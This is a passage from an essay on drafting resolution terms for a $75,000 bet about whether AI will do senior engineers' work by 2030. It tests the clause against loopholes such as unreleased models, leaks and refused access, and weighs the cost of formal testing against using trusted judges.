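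3. Also by the end of 2027, senior engineers who know the field but not the original solutions do the same 200 tasks without AI. The adjudicators store their work.
4. The AI gets the same documents and tools as the engineers. Someone who knows the project may answer questions from either side for up to half an hour per task, and each side may revise its work once after a review. Nobody may otherwise plan, choose or correct the AI's work.
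5. The AI may cost up to five times what the engineer's time cost for the same task, including failed attempts, and may take no longer. If the model has no public price, the adjudicators use the market rent of the chips it ran on.
6. Three judges who don't know who did the work vote to accept or reject it. The AI passes if they can be 95% confident, on a one-sided test, that its acceptance rate is no more than 10 points below the engineers'. Greenblatt may call for the test once.
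7. Only a passed test wins the bet for Greenblatt. If a credible report from inside a company appears before the deadline, testers may run the test afterwards, on the model in the report or one no better.
8. Three named adjudicators decide by majority. Each bettor picks one, and those two pick the third. None may work for an AI company or own shares in one, and each names a replacement.
9. Testers must finish by 30 June 2031.
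10. If there is a credible report but nobody can test the model by then, the bet is off. Greenblatt returns the $50,000 with interest at 4.5% a year.

Some of these numbers are arbitrary. The half hour of questions could be an hour, and the factor of five comes from Anthropic's definition of a competitive cost. It matters more that both men accept a number before they know which of them it will favour. The engineers do their share by 2027 because few people will still be used to working without AI in 2030. The staged use of inside reports follows the rule for provisional verdicts and gives testers six months to catch up.

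### Trying to break it

Suppose a company credibly reports in November 2030 that an unreleased model has taken over its senior engineers' work. If the company releases that model in March, the testers can run it and settle the bet. If the company releases only a stronger successor and it fails the test, Grilo wins, since the November model would presumably have failed too. But if the successor passes, that doesn't show that the November model could do the job.

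If the company never releases anything, the last term cancels the bet and Greenblatt returns about $65,000, including six years' interest from mid-2025. That is unfair to him, and he would be right not to sign. Under the earlier illustrative numbers, a credible but untested report leaves a 67% chance that the AI can do the job, so he should owe, on average, 33% of $75,000, or about $25,000.

A better rule is for the adjudicators to state a probability that the AI met the terms, and for Greenblatt to pay $75,000 multiplied by the probability that it did not. Each percentage point is then worth $750. The two men would probably argue about the figure, but a slightly different judgement of the company's honesty would no longer decide whether Greenblatt pays everything or nothing. The rule also handles the successor that passes and the "partial" results that trouble other forecasters.

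Suppose a released model passes the test, but at a cost of $40,000 per task. An engineer paid $150 an hour does a two-day task for $2,400, so the limit is $12,000 and Grilo wins. Greenblatt could reasonably object that he wanted a milestone that would arrive while people could still intervene, and that an AI company might pay $40,000 for work it urgently needed. Grilo could answer that nobody automates a job by paying nearly 17 times as much for it. The clause can't settle that disagreement, but they have to discuss it before the bet starts to agree on the clause. They could also ask the testers to publish the result without the cost limit, which would be useful to everyone else.

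A *disputed leak* is harder. In December 2030 a newspaper publishes documents, supposedly from inside a company, showing that agents have done all the work of its senior engineers since October. The company calls them misleading. The clause covers "a credible report from inside a company", and Grilo could argue that this means an official report. The clause should therefore state that a leak counts if the adjudicators can authenticate the documents, or if two people with direct knowledge confirm the story to them in confidence. A leak can only lead to a test, so a forged one can't win the bet outright. If the company then refuses a test, the adjudicators might put the probability at 40%, and Greenblatt would pay $45,000. That is still a large effect for documents whose context nobody outside the company can check.

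Companies can *refuse access* in several ways. If a company won't hand over records from 2025, little harm is done, because the adjudicators can use other organisations' records and will know by the end of 2027 whether they have enough. If they don't, both men should be able to withdraw their money then, with interest. If a company won't let anyone test a model, the money is divided by probability. A company might also sell a version with some skills held back, as Anthropic has done with skills that could speed up AI development. A failure by that version shouldn't count against the stronger one, so the clause must also require the testers to have the version described in the report.

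These repairs make the clause even longer, and someone could surely find another loophole. For example, a company might train a model heavily on work that resembles the secret tasks.

### Whether the precision is worth it

The obvious objection is the price. If the 200 tasks take an average of two days, the engineers' time alone would cost $480,000 at $150 an hour, more than six times the $75,000 at stake. The adjudicators, the judges and the AI would cost extra. By comparison, the expert whom Bosse and colleagues hired took an average of 13 minutes to settle each ordinary forecasting question. Greenblatt wasn't sure that even working out the wording was worth his time, and he was probably right if the only purpose was a private bet.

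Precision can also lead people to measure the wrong thing. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave an 80% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could rewrite a major open-source project from C into Rust. The project must have more than 500,000 lines, the new version must pass all the existing tests, and the open-source community must mostly agree after several months that it still works. Sumner's rewrite of Bun was long enough and passed its tests, but it started from Zig rather than C. It therefore doesn't count, even though it is relevant to whether AI can do such a job.

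The alternative is to trust a judge. Ren and Khoja do this in another forecast, about whether AI can write a number theory paper good enough for a leading journal. They allow the AI up to $100,000 of computing per paper and no detailed guidance, and let the mathematician Daniel Litt judge the quality. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* describes a $1,000 bet in which three agreed judges will review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026 and decide, for each, whether an agent did most of the work from a single high-level goal.

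A judge can recognise an absurd result that a written rule would require us to accept, and costs far less than 200 tasks. Three judges are better than one because, if each is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But judges can't make up for missing evidence. By 2030 one of them may have joined an AI company or come to think of "the engineer's job" as whatever engineers do by then. The judge of the ZeroPath question knew the work and had promised not to bet, but people still accused the judge of changing the test.

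For a bet of $75,000 between two people, three trusted judges are the better choice, provided they have written answers to the same ten points. They could also commission a small test. Fifty tasks a side would cost about $120,000 in engineers' time, which is too much for Greenblatt and Grilo alone but affordable if several bettors or a research organisation shared the cost. A test of that size could detect a gap of 20 points, but not one of 10.

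The full test makes more sense when a safety rule depends on the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds that refer to automated research. At October's list prices, $480,000 is about what 200 OpenAI researchers with median AI use would spend on AI in a day.
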